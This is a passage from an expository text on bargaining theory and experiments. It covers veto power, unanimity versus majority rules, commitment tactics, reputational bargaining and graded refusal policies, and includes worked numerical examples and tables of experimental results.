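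The Baron–Ferejohn model supports their concern. Suppose a proposal needs two of three votes, and one of the two must come from the veto holder. Each member is equally likely to propose, and again δ = 0.9. Let v be the veto holder's expected share and w the share that each of the others expects. When the veto holder proposes, he buys the vote of one of the others for 0.9w. When one of them proposes, she pays him 0.9v and leaves the third member out. So

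v = ⅓ × (1 − 0.9w) + ⅔ × 0.9v

and v + 2w = 1, since the three shares add up to the whole pie. The veto holder expects 73.3% of the pie and each of the others 13.3%. If all three had vetoes, each would expect 33.3%.

The veto is valuable because its holder's vote is always needed, while the other two members can replace each other. His expected share grows with patience, from 43% at δ = 0.5 to 96% at δ = 0.99. As δ approaches 1, the share left for members without a veto falls to zero, a general result that Nunnari credits to a 1996 article by the economist Eyal Winter.

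A deadline weakens the veto holder. If talks can last only two rounds, whoever proposes in the second round takes everything, because even the veto holder would get nothing by refusing. Each member therefore expects 30 if the first proposal fails. With this deadline, the veto holder averages 43.3 instead of 73.3, and the others average 28.3 each.

Nunnari studies a committee that divides a new budget in every period, with the last agreement remaining in force until members replace it. Suppose the current division is 40 for the veto holder and 30 for each of the other two members, and that members care only about the present. When the veto holder proposes, he can offer 70–30–0, which the second member accepts because he still gets 30. The next time he proposes, he needs only one other vote. The third member now has nothing to lose and will support 100–0–0, and the veto holder then blocks every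 change.

Members who care about the future resist this. The second member knows that he will be in a weaker position once the veto holder has 70, so he demands more than 30 for his vote. In Nunnari's equilibrium, the veto holder still gets arbitrarily close to taking everything, but this takes longer when members are more patient. Patience therefore helps him when the group divides a single pie, but slows him down when it divides a new one each period. He may even support a change that reduces his own share, because it also leaves another member with less, and that member will later accept a smaller share in return for his vote.

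If every member has a veto, repeated bargaining does not change the stationary payoffs. Nunnari reports that Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann found them to be the same in a standing committee as in the Baron–Ferejohn game, where members make a single decision.

In Nunnari's model of a committee with a lone veto holder, letting him propose less often only slows his gains, as long as he keeps some chance of proposing. If only the other members may propose, he can still block any change that would hurt him, but he never gets more than his initial share.

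## Does a unanimity rule cause delay, and whom does it protect?

In the standard model of group bargaining, members agree at once under any voting rule, and giving everyone a veto raises nobody's average payoff. People who design constitutions, by contrast, worry that a unanimity rule will slow a group down, and some accept the delay in order to protect members whom the rest would outvote.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), as summarized by Miller and Vanberg, considers someone choosing a voting rule for his group before he knows which side of future decisions he will be on. He faces a trade-off between two costs. *External costs* are the harm he suffers when others make decisions against his interests. They are highest if any single member can act for the group, fall as more members must consent, and reach zero under unanimity, because he can then block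 whatever would hurt him. *Decision costs* are the time and effort members spend reaching agreement, and these rise as more of them must consent. The best rule has the lowest total cost, so a group might sensibly use a majority for routine business and unanimity for changes to its constitution.

Decision costs are highest under unanimity because anyone can withhold consent until the others concede something, so everyone has a reason to haggle.

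Guttman objected in 1998 that unanimity also blocks projects that do more good than harm. Suppose a road would bring six villagers 20 each and cost four others 10 each. The four would vote no, although the village would gain 80 overall. Miller and Vanberg reply that the six could pay the four slightly more than 10 each, and then everyone would vote yes. This works if the six know how much the four would lose, but the project can still fail if they don't.

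### More votes or tougher voters

Even if a veto does not change anyone's behaviour, a group that needs every vote will fail to agree more often than one that needs a majority. If each member accepts a proposal with probability 0.95, independently of the others, ten members all accept 60% of the time. Twenty-seven members, the number of states in the European Union, all accept only 25% of the time, so they would need four attempts on average. A majority of the 27 would almost certainly accept the first proposal.

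But the voting rule may also change how people vote. Under unanimity, a member might accept more readily because he does not want to be the one who blocks the project, and proposers might offer more because they need everyone. Buchanan and Tullock instead expected a veto to make each member hold out for more. In Piazolo and Vanberg's model, seeming hard to please helps a member under unanimity but may get him left out under majority rule. Small changes in behaviour would matter a great deal. If the chance that each member accepts fell from 0.95 to 0.90, ten members would all accept only 35% of the time, and 27 members only 6%.

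### An experiment with groups of three

Miller and Vanberg tested this with 48 students at Oxford, who divided £20 in groups of three. The amount shrank by 10% after each failed proposal (a discount factor δ of 0.9). For half the students, a proposal needed two votes to pass, and for the other half it needed all three. Everyone played 15 games with changing partners and was paid for one game drawn at random. In each round, all three members made a proposal and voted on all the proposals, and then the computer picked the one that counted.

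First proposals passed 87% of the time under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. The difference is statistically significant, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than the significance test suggests, because the test treats the votes as independent and the same students voted many times.

Under unanimity, 99% of proposers asked to keep between 31% and 40%, and only 11% asked for as much as the theory predicts (38% to 40%). The failures therefore did not come from proposers asking for more than the theory predicts.

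Responders were more likely to refuse under unanimity, but only when offers were low. When offered more than 31%, they accepted about 90% of the time under either rule. At the predicted offer of 30% or 31%, they refused 48% of the time under majority rule and 64% under unanimity. Below that, they refused 92% of the time under majority rule and 100% under unanimity.

Responders who refused an offer under unanimity gained very little. In 22 cases, a responder voted against the proposal that the computer picked, refusing 28% of the pie on average. In the next round, the others offered these responders an average of 32%, but the pie had shrunk from £20 to £18, so the offer rose only from £5.60 to £5.76. A responder who accepted the new offer gained 16 pence on average if the proposal passed, while the group lost £2. He might do better if the computer then picked his own proposal, and worse if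 the next proposal failed too. With only 22 cases, the 16 pence may be due to chance.

### Larger groups and faster-shrinking pies

Buchanan and Tullock also expected unanimous agreement to become harder to reach as groups grow. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) compared groups of three and seven in a later experiment with 101 Oxford students. The pie now shrank by half after each failure to agree.

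The table combines both experiments. The last column gives the estimated share of the pie that a group loses to delay, assuming later proposals pass as often as first ones. If a proposal passes with probability q, the group can expect to keep q / (1 − δ(1 − q)) of the pie.

| Group size | Value the pie keeps after a failure | Rule | First proposals that passed | Estimated loss from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
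| 3 | 90% | Majority | 87% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 90% | Unanimity | 70% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 50% | Majority | 88% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 50% | Unanimity | 74% | 14.9% |
| 7 | 50% | Majority | 75% | 14.3% |
| 7 | 50% | Unanimity | 67% | 19.8% |

Larger groups passed proposals less often under both rules, but unanimity did not reduce the passage rate more in larger groups. The reduction was 14 percentage points in groups of three and 8 in groups of seven, a difference that may be due to chance.

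The earlier finding that a veto makes voters tougher held only in groups of three, where unanimity made responders more likely to refuse an offer below half, the equal share between two partners. In groups of seven, responders offered less than an equal share accepted 75% of the time under unanimity and 51% under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg attribute the failures mainly to the number of votes needed and to the many people who refuse less than an equal share. Proposers also asked for more in larger groups. Under unanimity, they asked for 1.07 times an equal share in groups of three and 1.28 times in groups of seven.

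Assuming that votes are independent exaggerates how much adding voters reduces the chance of unanimous agreement. In groups of seven under a unanimity rule, responders voted yes 91% of the time. If the six responders had voted independently, they would all have accepted 57% of proposals, but 67% passed because responders tended to object to the same ones.

The estimates also show how much someone choosing unanimity in advance would give up. In the first experiment, the extra delay under unanimity cost each member about 18 pence on average. In the last ten games under majority rule, 78% of proposals gave one member nothing, so each member had roughly a one in four chance of getting nothing. Most people would probably pay 18 pence to avoid that risk. When the pie loses half its value after each failed proposal, the same protection costs about 57 pence in a group of three.

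### Does the delay come from the procedure?

In these experiments, only one proposal counted in each round. A proposer might therefore expect a larger share than the others thought fair, and this disagreement could cause delay that would not occur in ordinary talks. *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining* (Tremewan and Vanberg, 2018) removed this restriction. Groups of three in Vienna saw a triangle of circles on a screen, each representing a way to divide 30 euros. Any player could click on any circle at any time. The money shrank by 10% every ten seconds, and the game ended when enough players had stayed on the same circle for five seconds.

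Delay was still more common under unanimity, where groups took more than ten seconds to agree in 46% of games, compared with 25% under majority rule. They also lost more of the money, 15% compared with 4%. Yet 90% of the unanimity games ended in an equal split, so most groups that delayed eventually agreed to divide the money equally.

Under unanimity, students who clicked more often on divisions that gave them over a third earned less on average. But holding out sometimes got a player a larger share of a smaller total. In 19 unanimity games, a player ended up with more than a third of what was left, and 18 of these games took longer than ten seconds. That player had usually never clicked on a division that gave him a third or less.

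Agranov and Tergiman (2018), in *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, found that letting members communicate eliminated the inefficiency under unanimity. But in Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2023), *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, when the pie was always 24 dollars, students who could chat freely still turned down 26% of proposals under unanimity, against 8% under majority rule. Nearly all equal splits passed under both rules, so the rejected proposals were mostly unequal ones.

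In Merkel and Vanberg's (2020) *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, each second of discussion made it more likely that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal, leaving each player with a fallback payoff. Unanimity led to longer discussions and more breakdowns when the fallbacks were unequal, but not when they were equal. Players with equal fallbacks have an obvious division to settle on and less to argue about.

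### When waiting is worthwhile

In the cases so far, delay has only reduced the pie. But a bankrupt firm may become more valuable while its creditors negotiate, and a building site may be worth more once the city has decided where to put a new station. A group that settles early in such a situation can lose more than one that waits.

Antonio Merlo and Charles Wilson developed the theory of bargaining under a unanimity rule when the size of the pie changes at random. In 2002, Hülya Eraslan and Merlo compared unanimity with majority rule. If members ignore how earlier rounds went, a group that needs unanimous consent waits exactly when waiting is worthwhile on average, but a group using majority rule may settle too early.

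The experiment by Agranov and colleagues shows how this happens. Three members start with a pie of 24 dollars. If they do not agree, there is a 20% chance that the game ends and nobody gets anything. Otherwise, the next pie is either 24 or 48 dollars, with even chances. Let W be the average amount a group gets from the start of the second round if it always holds out for 48. Half the time it gets 48 at once, and half the time it has to face the 20% risk again:

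W = ½ × 48 + ½ × 0.8 × W

This gives W = 40, so waiting in the first round is worth 0.8 × 40 = 32 dollars, more than the 24 dollars available now.

Under unanimity, each member can expect a third of the $32, or $10.67, by waiting. The proposer has only $24 to divide now, which is too little to give all three members that much, so the group waits. Under majority rule, she can pay one member $10.67, keep $13.33, and give the third member nothing. She does better than by waiting, and her partner does no worse. Since everyone can foresee such early settlements, they expect less than $10.67 from waiting, and in equilibrium the partner accepts $9.60.

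If the larger pie is 96 dollars, waiting is worth 64 dollars in total, or 21.33 to each member. A proposer who paid one partner 21.33 would keep only 2.67, so a majority should wait too.

Agranov and colleagues tested both versions with students in San Diego, who played 12 games each. The proposer could make an offer or pass to the next round. The table shows how often groups left a $24 pie undivided, and how many of their agreements divided the larger pie.

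| Larger pie | Rule | Predicted delay when the pie was 24 | Actual delay | Agreements over the larger pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Majority | 0% | 54% | 30% |
| 48 | Unanimity | 100% | 80% | 56% |
| 96 | Majority | 100% | 73% | 51% |
| 96 | Unanimity | 100% | 95% | 86% |

Groups waited more often under unanimity than under majority rule in both versions. When the larger pie was $48, proposers passed about half the time under either rule, so the difference came from the votes on their proposals. Groups rejected 58% of proposals to divide the $24 under unanimity and 7% under majority rule. Under unanimity, they rejected 43% of equal splits. In almost half of the rejections, a single member cast the deciding vote and kept the group from settling too early.

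Majorities waited more than the theory predicts when the larger pie was 48, and less when it was 96. Agranov and colleagues think two opposing effects explain this. Many majority groups shared the money among all three members, which made waiting less risky because nobody was certain to lose out. But the students also disliked risk, and under majority rule a member who waits can lose everything if the game ends or the others leave him out.

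Waiting did not always earn groups more money. When the larger pie was $48, chance ended 30% of unanimity games before any agreement, compared with 15% of majority games, partly because the unanimity groups were unlucky. The reported frequencies imply that these groups earned about $26 on average under either rule. When the larger pie was $96, the implied averages were about $56 under unanimity and $47 under majority rule.

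### Whom a veto protects

In these experiments, a veto mainly benefits the player a majority would have left out. In the last six games in Vienna, 83% of majority agreements gave one player nothing, while every unanimous agreement gave all three players something. But no player could lose money they already had, so the experiments measure the risk of missing out on a gain, not the harm to outvoted members that Buchanan and Tullock had in mind.

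A member who can veto a harmful plan still depends on the proposer to put a better one to a vote. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Fuad Ali, 2026) tested this situation with AI language models playing three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative chose a single plan, and all three then voted on it. If a unanimous vote failed, each group kept a known fallback. In 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B, the representative whose group stood to lose always asked for a plan that would benefit everyone. The proposer usually offered something else, and only 6 games ended in a mutually beneficial agreement. When the proposer could see how many groups would gain from each plan, 31 did. Across both versions, the threatened representative vetoed all 83 harmful offers, and all 37 offers that benefited everyone passed. In earlier games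 with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, all at one group's expense, while 2 passed under unanimity, both of which benefited everyone. The payoffs were known and there was only one final offer, so longer negotiations might go differently.

When only one member has a veto, it protects him and leaves the others with less. In *Veto power in committees*, Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010) had groups of three bargain under majority rule, but in some groups one member could block any decision. The groups with a veto holder took longer to decide and reached less consensus. The veto holder received larger shares, both when he proposed and when he responded, and the other members were much more willing to compromise than he was.

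In an experiment from Sung's dissertation, *Essays on veto bargaining games* (2007), three members divided a pie that lost either 5% or 50% of its value after each failure to agree. If all three are equally likely to propose, a lone veto holder should in theory refuse anything below 80% of the pie when it shrinks by 5%, and anything below 21% when it shrinks by 50%. According to the abstract, members whose votes the proposer sought generally held out for more than the predicted minimum. The exception was the veto holder when the pie shrank by 5%, whose predicted share was already so large that he had little room to ask for more. Members without a veto tended to favour each other in their votes and proposals, but this did not increase their final shares.

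A unanimity rule also protects only those who have a vote. For example, a wage agreement may cover many workers who have no representative in the talks. In *On the Impact of Quotas and Decision Rules in Ultimatum Collective Bargaining*, Feicht, Grimm and colleagues (2015) had one person propose how to divide 100 euros between herself and two groups of three. Everyone in the same group had to get the same amount. A committee of three then accepted or refused the offer, and a refusal left all seven people with nothing. The committee had either two members from one group and one from the other, or all three from the same group.

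| Committee members from each group | Rule | Proposer's demand (euros) | Offer to each person in the group with more members | Offer to each person in the other group | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | Unanimity | 27.1 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 100% |
| 2 and 1 | Majority | 33.8 | 14.0 | 8.1 | 81% |
| 3 and 0 | Unanimity | 34.9 | 16.3 | 5.4 | 63% |
| 3 and 0 | Majority | 35.5 | 16.4 | 5.1 | 88% |

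The unanimity rule had the highest acceptance rate when both groups had a veto and the lowest when only one did. With vetoes on both sides, proposers could see that they had to treat the groups almost equally, and the committees accepted all 16 offers. With only one group on the committee, members seemed to disagree about how to treat the absent group, refusing some offers that gave it nothing and others that gave it as much as their own group. Sixteen offers per version are too few to measure refusal rates precisely, but they suggest that unanimity works better when everyone can see which offer is acceptable.

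In further sessions, Feicht and colleagues let the proposer and the committee chat for five minutes before the offer. The committees then accepted every offer in all four versions. When both groups had a veto, all nine proposers made the same offer, 14 euros for each person and 16 for themselves. When only one group sat on a committee that had to be unanimous, the average offer to its members rose from 16.3 to 19.7 euros. People in the other group, who could not join the chat, received 6.2 euros instead of 5.4.

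## Can a party gain by binding itself to refuse?

A landowner who cares only about money gains little by threatening to turn down 59 out of 100, because the builder knows he would accept it. He could do better by arranging in advance that accepting would leave him worse off than refusing. Such an arrangement is a form of *commitment*, a step that makes a party refuse any offer below a stated share. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes many such arrangements and the paradox behind them, that in bargaining "weakness is often strength".

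### How to tie your own hands

Schelling's main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000, which the seller would accept if he had to. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000. At a price of $16,500, the house would now cost him $21,500, including the lost bet, so he would rather walk away. The seller can see this and sells for $16,000.

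If the bet were only $3,000, the buyer would still pay up to $17,000 for the house. A seller who held out for that price would get it, and the buyer would gain nothing, because the price and the lost bet would add up to the $20,000 the house is worth to him.

The seller's best defence is to approach the third person, who earns nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The seller can threaten to sell at that price and offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet. The commitment is therefore secure only if the third person is hard to reach or has a reason never to renegotiate. Betting with many people would also make the bet harder to cancel.

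Bargainers can also bind themselves in more ordinary ways. They can send a delegate with a narrow mandate, such as an agent whose board has authorized $16,000 and will not meet again for months. They can also make a public pledge. Union leaders who want $2 an hour may persuade their members that the company can afford it and that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for less. The leaders would then lose their jobs if they accepted $1.60, and the company knows it. Governments can use public opinion in the same way. A party that expects many other negotiations can argue that a concession in this one would weaken it in the others.

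All these methods work only if the other side knows about the commitment. A public pledge has no force if the public never learns what the negotiators agreed, so parties that fear a deadlock may insist on secret talks. Schelling also thinks a principle makes a firmer commitment than a number. Few people would believe that a union could never accept a cent less than $2.07, but they might believe that it could not give up the principle that wages must keep pace with prices. An opponent can then help the union retreat by showing that the principle also allows a lower figure.

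### Would a responder use this power?

In the ultimatum game, a responder who could bind himself before hearing the offer would in effect become the proposer. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested this with 12 euros to divide. If the players failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. A selfish responder should therefore bind himself to refuse anything under 10, and the proposer should give him 10.

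Responders who could commit to refusing any offer below a stated demand asked for about half. They demanded less than proposers did in the ordinary ultimatum game, although the incentives were the same. When both players could commit at the same moment, both tended to insist on half. The proposers had no reason to commit, since they could have waited and then offered the responder what he had demanded.

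In the later rounds, nearly every pair agreed when commitments were possible, while refusals continued in the ordinary game. This is probably because proposers could see the responder's minimum instead of having to guess it. Chlaß and Miettinen attribute the modest demands to reciprocity and to a belief that both players should have an equal opportunity to gain.

In a 2024 experiment by Chen and others, responders chose a minimum offer and a penalty for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was large enough to make the threat credible, but responders often chose one that was too small. In a 2001 experiment by Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy, proposers and responders alike earned more if they sent a delegate to bargain for them.

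### When both sides bind themselves

A party gets nearly everything if it alone can commit, or if both can and it commits first, provided that the other finds out in time. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter, with each offer binding its writer as soon as he signs it. Both may be bound before either letter arrives, and if their demands are incompatible, there is no sale.

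Vincent Crawford turned this idea into a formal model in 1982. Topi Miettinen summarizes it in a chapter of a 2022 book on bargaining edited by Karagözoğlu and Hyndman. Two bargainers first choose simultaneously whether to attempt a commitment. Chance then determines how much each would lose by backing down, and the loss is occasionally too large for any deal to be worthwhile. Crawford found that if such large losses are not very likely, the model has only one equilibrium, in which the bargainers make incompatible demands.

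In a simplified example, two people would split 100 equally if neither pledged anything. Each may instead pledge to refuse anything under 90, and each pledge has a 50% chance of holding. If only one pledge holds, the person who made it gets 90 and the other gets 10. If both hold, neither gets anything.

| | The other person stays flexible | The other person pledges |
|---|---|---|
| You stay flexible | 50 | 30 |
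| You pledge | 70 | 37.5 |

The figures are your average earnings. You earn more by pledging whatever the other person does, and so do they, so you both pledge and earn 37.5 each, although you would each earn 50 if neither pledged.

More reliable pledges can prevent deadlock. If each pledge held nine times out of ten, a person facing a pledge would average 14 by staying flexible and only 9.5 by pledging too, so one side would probably give way. Dutta (2010), in *On the Limits of Disagreement*, stresses that whether rational bargainers end in deadlock depends on what a commitment needs to succeed.

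Ellingsen and Miettinen showed in 2008 that even a tiny cost of attempting a commitment makes deadlock much more likely. Nobody will bear that cost to insist on a share he would get anyway, so neither side commits to a modest demand. Each demands the whole pie instead. A side that stays flexible gets nothing if the other's demand holds, so neither has a reason to hold back. If commitments almost always hold, deadlock is almost certain.

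The result depends on both sides moving without seeing what the other has done. According to Miettinen's chapter, in later models where the second side sees the first's attempt to bind itself before deciding, the first side asks for less. It leaves the second enough that a counter-pledge isn't worth the risk, and they agree.

If deadlocks end when a commitment happens to collapse, a dispute that has lasted ten weeks should be about as likely to end in the next week as one that has lasted two. A 1988 study by Nicholas Kiefer found this pattern in American labour disputes, which gives the idea some support. Models in which the parties gradually learn each other's stakes instead predict that settlement becomes more likely over time, and a study of British health insurance claims found that pattern.

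### Pledges in a group of three

*Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg 2024) adds commitments to the Baron–Ferejohn game, in which a random draw picks a proposer in each round. Before the draw, each member may pledge to refuse anything below a stated share. Each pledge then holds with probability ρ, independently of the others, and everyone sees which ones held. A pledge might collapse because new facts undermine the reason a member gave for it. If the round ends without agreement, the pie shrinks and members make new pledges.

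Suppose three members must all agree, and each expects a share v of the pie at the start of a round. A member whose pledge has collapsed will accept his continuation value, δv. If only one pledge holds, its owner can therefore claim 1 − 2δv, leaving δv for each of the others. In the aggressive equilibrium, all three members pledge to claim 1 − 2δv, each hoping to be the only one whose pledge holds.

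If two or three pledges hold, they are incompatible and the round is wasted. If none holds, the proposer keeps 1 − 2δv. The chance of agreement in a round is therefore

q = (1 − ρ)³ + 3ρ(1 − ρ)² = (1 − ρ)²(1 + 2ρ)

and the three members together expect q / (1 − δ(1 − q)) of the original pie. Each expects a third of that, which gives v. The table uses δ = 0.9, and the shares are percentages of the pie that remains when they agree.

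| Chance that each pledge holds (ρ) | Chance of agreement in a round | Share of a lone successful pledger | Share of each other member | Average loss from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 65% | 43.1 | 28.5 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 22% | 56.0 | 22.0 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 86.6 | 6.7 | 78% |

This equilibrium exists for every value of ρ, even when it destroys most of the pie, because no member can gain by lowering his pledge. In the last row, a member who wants an agreement when one of the others is holding out for 86.6 has to accept 6.7. He can expect the equivalent of 6.7 if the round fails, so lowering his pledge gains him nothing and gives up the chance of 86.6.

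Under some conditions, the game also has an efficient equilibrium, in which each member pledges exactly one third and they agree at once. The danger is that somebody will ask for slightly more. When a pledge of 33.3 collapses, its owner accepts 30, and the proposer keeps the other 3.3. A member could try to capture that amount by raising his own pledge to 36.7. Provided that his pledge holds, he gains 3.3 if at least one other pledge collapses and he is not the proposer, and he loses 3.3 if both other pledges hold. The higher pledge pays if

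⅔ × (1 − ρ²) > ρ²

which is true when ρ is below √(2/5), or about 0.63. In that case every stationary equilibrium involves delay. Reliable pledges therefore make the efficient equilibrium possible, but they also make the aggressive one far more destructive.

Larger groups need more reliable pledges, because at least one pledge is more likely to collapse and leave something for others to take. With n members, the efficient equilibrium exists only if ρ is at least ((n − 1)/(2n − 1)) to the power 1/(n − 1). That is about 0.82 for five members, 0.92 for ten and 0.97 for 27. Delay in the aggressive equilibrium also wastes more of the pie as the group grows. When ρ is 0.4, it wastes 5% with three members and 67% with ten.

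The size of the loss depends on whether a member's pledge lapses when he becomes the proposer. Miettinen and Vanberg assumed that it does in the 2023 version of the model. Under this assumption, with ρ = 0.9, a lone successful pledger gets 58% and delay destroys only 30% of the pie. An efficient equilibrium also exists whenever ρ is at least one half. The basic result survives, but the 78% is not a reliable forecast.

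Meeting more often only partly helps. If pledges collapse at random times, few collapse between rounds that are close together, so ρ approaches 1 and the efficient equilibrium always exists. The aggressive equilibrium also remains, but it leaves everyone with almost nothing, because two of the three pledges would have to collapse at nearly the same time.

### Why leaving one member out changes everything

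This delay disappears from the model if a proposal can pass without one member's vote. Suppose two votes out of three are enough and everyone has pledged to refuse anything under 40. The proposer needs only one other vote, so whenever both pledges hold, she will choose a member who has lowered his to 39 over one who still demands 40. The other member then has a reason to ask for 38. They undercut each other until they reach 30, which they would have accepted without any pledge. The members agree at once on the usual 70–30–0 split.

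Miettinen and Vanberg prove that the same thing happens in a group of any size, even if the rule requires the consent of all members but one. In a group of 27, the proposer leaves out only one member, but each member wants to avoid being the one left out.

In their model, the excluded member only misses a gain. If a decision could leave him worse off than before, the group would be reducing delay at the risk of harming him. They expect that risk to be much lower under an all-but-one rule than under an ordinary qualified majority.

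### A reputation for stubbornness

A bargainer may gain even without a real commitment if others think he might have one. In 1991, Roger Myerson introduced obstinate bargainers, who demand a fixed share and never accept less. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Abreu and Gul modeled bargaining in which each side is unsure whether the other is obstinate. Flexible bargainers then imitate the obstinate ones. According to *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey by Jack Fanning and Alexander Wolitzky, the result is a *war of attrition*, in which each side waits for the other to give in.

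Suppose that the builder and the landowner each demand 60 of the 100, and that a payoff loses 2% of its value for each month of delay. Either can end the dispute by accepting 40. Waiting another month costs 0.8 (2% of 40) and brings an extra 20 if the other side gives in, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that is at least 4% a month. In equilibrium, each gives in at exactly this rate, and neither can expect more than the 40 available at the start. Two flexible bargainers therefore lose a fifth of the pie on average.

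As the months pass, each bargainer becomes more convinced that the other really is obstinate. If one person in a hundred is obstinate, the last flexible bargainer gives in after about 115 months.

Greedier demands do worse in this contest. Suppose the landowner demands 60 and the builder demands 50. The builder would get 40 by giving in and 50 by outlasting the landowner, so she is willing to wait if he gives in at a rate of 8% a month. He would get 50 by giving in and 60 by outlasting her, so he will wait only if she gives in at 10%. Because a flexible builder would give in sooner, he becomes convinced that she is obstinate faster than she becomes convinced that he is. In equilibrium, he must therefore sometimes give in at the start. He does so 60% of the time if one person in a hundred is obstinate, and 94% of the time if one in a million is.

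This explains Abreu and Gul's main result. As obstinate people become rare, delay disappears, and if there are many kinds of obstinacy to imitate, the division depends only on patience. If delay costs a builder 2% a month and a landowner 8%, they split the gain 80–20, with the builder getting the larger share, just as they do in Rubinstein's model when offers follow each other quickly. So a small doubt about whether someone will compromise gives him no advantage beyond his patience, as long as the other side can create the same doubt.

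In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) reproduced the model in the laboratory by adding obstinate players to the game. Participants imitated these players, as the theory predicts, although some instead conceded to them in their opening demands.

Miettinen's chapter suggests that a fair division gives a bargainer a moral reason to stand firm, and that selfish people can pose as fair-minded. Many people may be doing so. When players have contributed unequally to the pie, several divisions can seem fair, and each side can insist on the one that suits it. Delay is common in experiments with unequal contributions.

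### Refusing some of the time

A responder who wants a fair share could refuse every offer below half. If the proposer knows this, she offers half and he never has to refuse. But if she thinks that 60–40 is fair and won't offer him more than 40, both get nothing.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a softer policy in 2013 for agents that can predict each other, such as computer programs that can read each other's code. An agent may accept less than it considers fair, but only if the other side also ends up with less than its fair share. In the ultimatum game, a responder can achieve this by refusing low offers at random.

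Suppose the pie is 10 and the responder thinks 5 is fair. If the proposer offers 4, she keeps 6 when he accepts. He accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so that she earns just under 5 on average. In general, he accepts an offer of x below 5 with probability just under 5 / (10 − x).

| Offer | Highest chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 |
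| 4 | 83% | 5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 71% | 5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 63% | 5 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 56% | 5 | 0.6 |

The true chances of acceptance are slightly lower than those in the table, so every unfair offer earns her a little less than 5. Flat refusal also removes the profit from unfair offers, but it punishes a slightly unfair offer as harshly as an insulting one. After an offer of 4.9, it always destroys the whole pie, while *graded refusal* does so only about 2% of the time.

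Laboratory responders do something similar as a group, though not always effectively. In the Slovak experiment, they refused offers a little below half often enough to make such offers unprofitable when the pie was smallest, but not when it was larger.

### Objections to graded refusal

Graded refusal does not determine which division is fair, so a responder can also use it to commit to a greedy demand. He could decide that his fair share is 8 and accept an offer of 5 with a probability just under 2/5. A proposer who cares only about money would then offer him 8, because any lower offer would earn her less than 2 on average.

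The greedy claim fails against someone equally determined. If she always insists on 5–5, he accepts only two times in five and averages 2, when a modest responder would have received 5. Claiming too much is therefore profitable only against people who will adapt, as with Schelling's commitments.

Honest disagreement still wastes money. If the builder sincerely believes in a 60–40 split and the landowner in a 50–50 split, the landowner refuses an offer of 40 one time in six. The builder then averages 50 and the landowner 33.3.

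Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful alternative, in which each side gets the share that the other considers fair for it. The builder therefore receives 50, the landowner receives 40, and they throw away the remaining 10. Neither can gain by adopting a more selfish idea of fairness, because each side's idea affects only the other's payoff.

Critics of this proposal pointed out that for the same reason, neither side has anything to lose by being harsh. The landowner could declare that the builder deserves only 10, or threaten to do so to extract concessions. Yudkowsky's version makes each side lose a little whenever it reduces the other's share, which gives both a reason to be moderate. As that loss shrinks towards zero, the two proposals give almost the same result. Armstrong's also requires some way to destroy part of one person's share, which a responder who can only say yes or no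 doesn't have.

The policy also has a credibility problem. When offered 4 out of 10, the landowner gets 4 by accepting but averages only 3.3 by following the policy, so he is tempted to accept every time. A proposer who sees a single acceptance can't tell whether the landowner was following the policy or had given in. A program can show that it follows the policy by revealing its code, and a person can do so through a long public record, but a stranger in a single encounter can't.

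When there are several responders, they have to coordinate how often each one refuses. Suppose that ten people must all agree on dividing 100, and the proposer offers each of the nine others 9 and keeps 19. To prevent the proposer from gaining over an equal split, the group needs to refuse a little under half the time. If each of the nine responders independently accepts with a probability of 53%, the proposal passes only 0.3% of the time. They could each accept 93% of the time instead, but the proposer would still profit if several of them accepted everything. It is also unclear whether a responder who has been offered a fair share should refuse on behalf of somebody who hasn't.

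*Cooperative Oracles* later formalized Yudkowsky's idea for any number of players. Each player has a "fair set", the outcomes in which he does not feel exploited. Whatever the others do, he must have some response that keeps the outcome in this set, and the set must not change abruptly as their behaviour changes. Under these conditions, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that all the fair sets overlap. The players then choose an outcome in the overlap that they cannot improve for one player without hurting another.

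In one of its examples, two players can each cooperate, which lowers their own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If both always cooperate, each gets 1. But each thinks he should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always does, which would give him 1.1 and the other 0.8. If he gets less than 1.1, he insists that the other fall short of 0.8 by a tenth as much. The best outcome that both accept gives each about 0.77, so their disagreement leaves them with 23% less than full cooperation would.

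The procedure can leave several possible outcomes. If one player accepts any outcome in which he cooperates, and the other objects only to getting less than his partner, many outcomes are acceptable to both and none is better for both than the rest. The players then have to choose among them in some other way, and their interests in that choice conflict.

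## What happens when one owner or one state can block a real project?

In most bargaining experiments, nobody spends money before the parties agree, but a builder who needs several adjoining plots often buys them one at a time and may have paid for most of the site before she reaches the last owner. He can then delay selling and ask for far more than his land is worth to him, because without it she loses what she has already spent. A party whose consent or property is indispensable and who delays agreement to get better terms is called a *holdout*.

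### Buying a site one plot at a time

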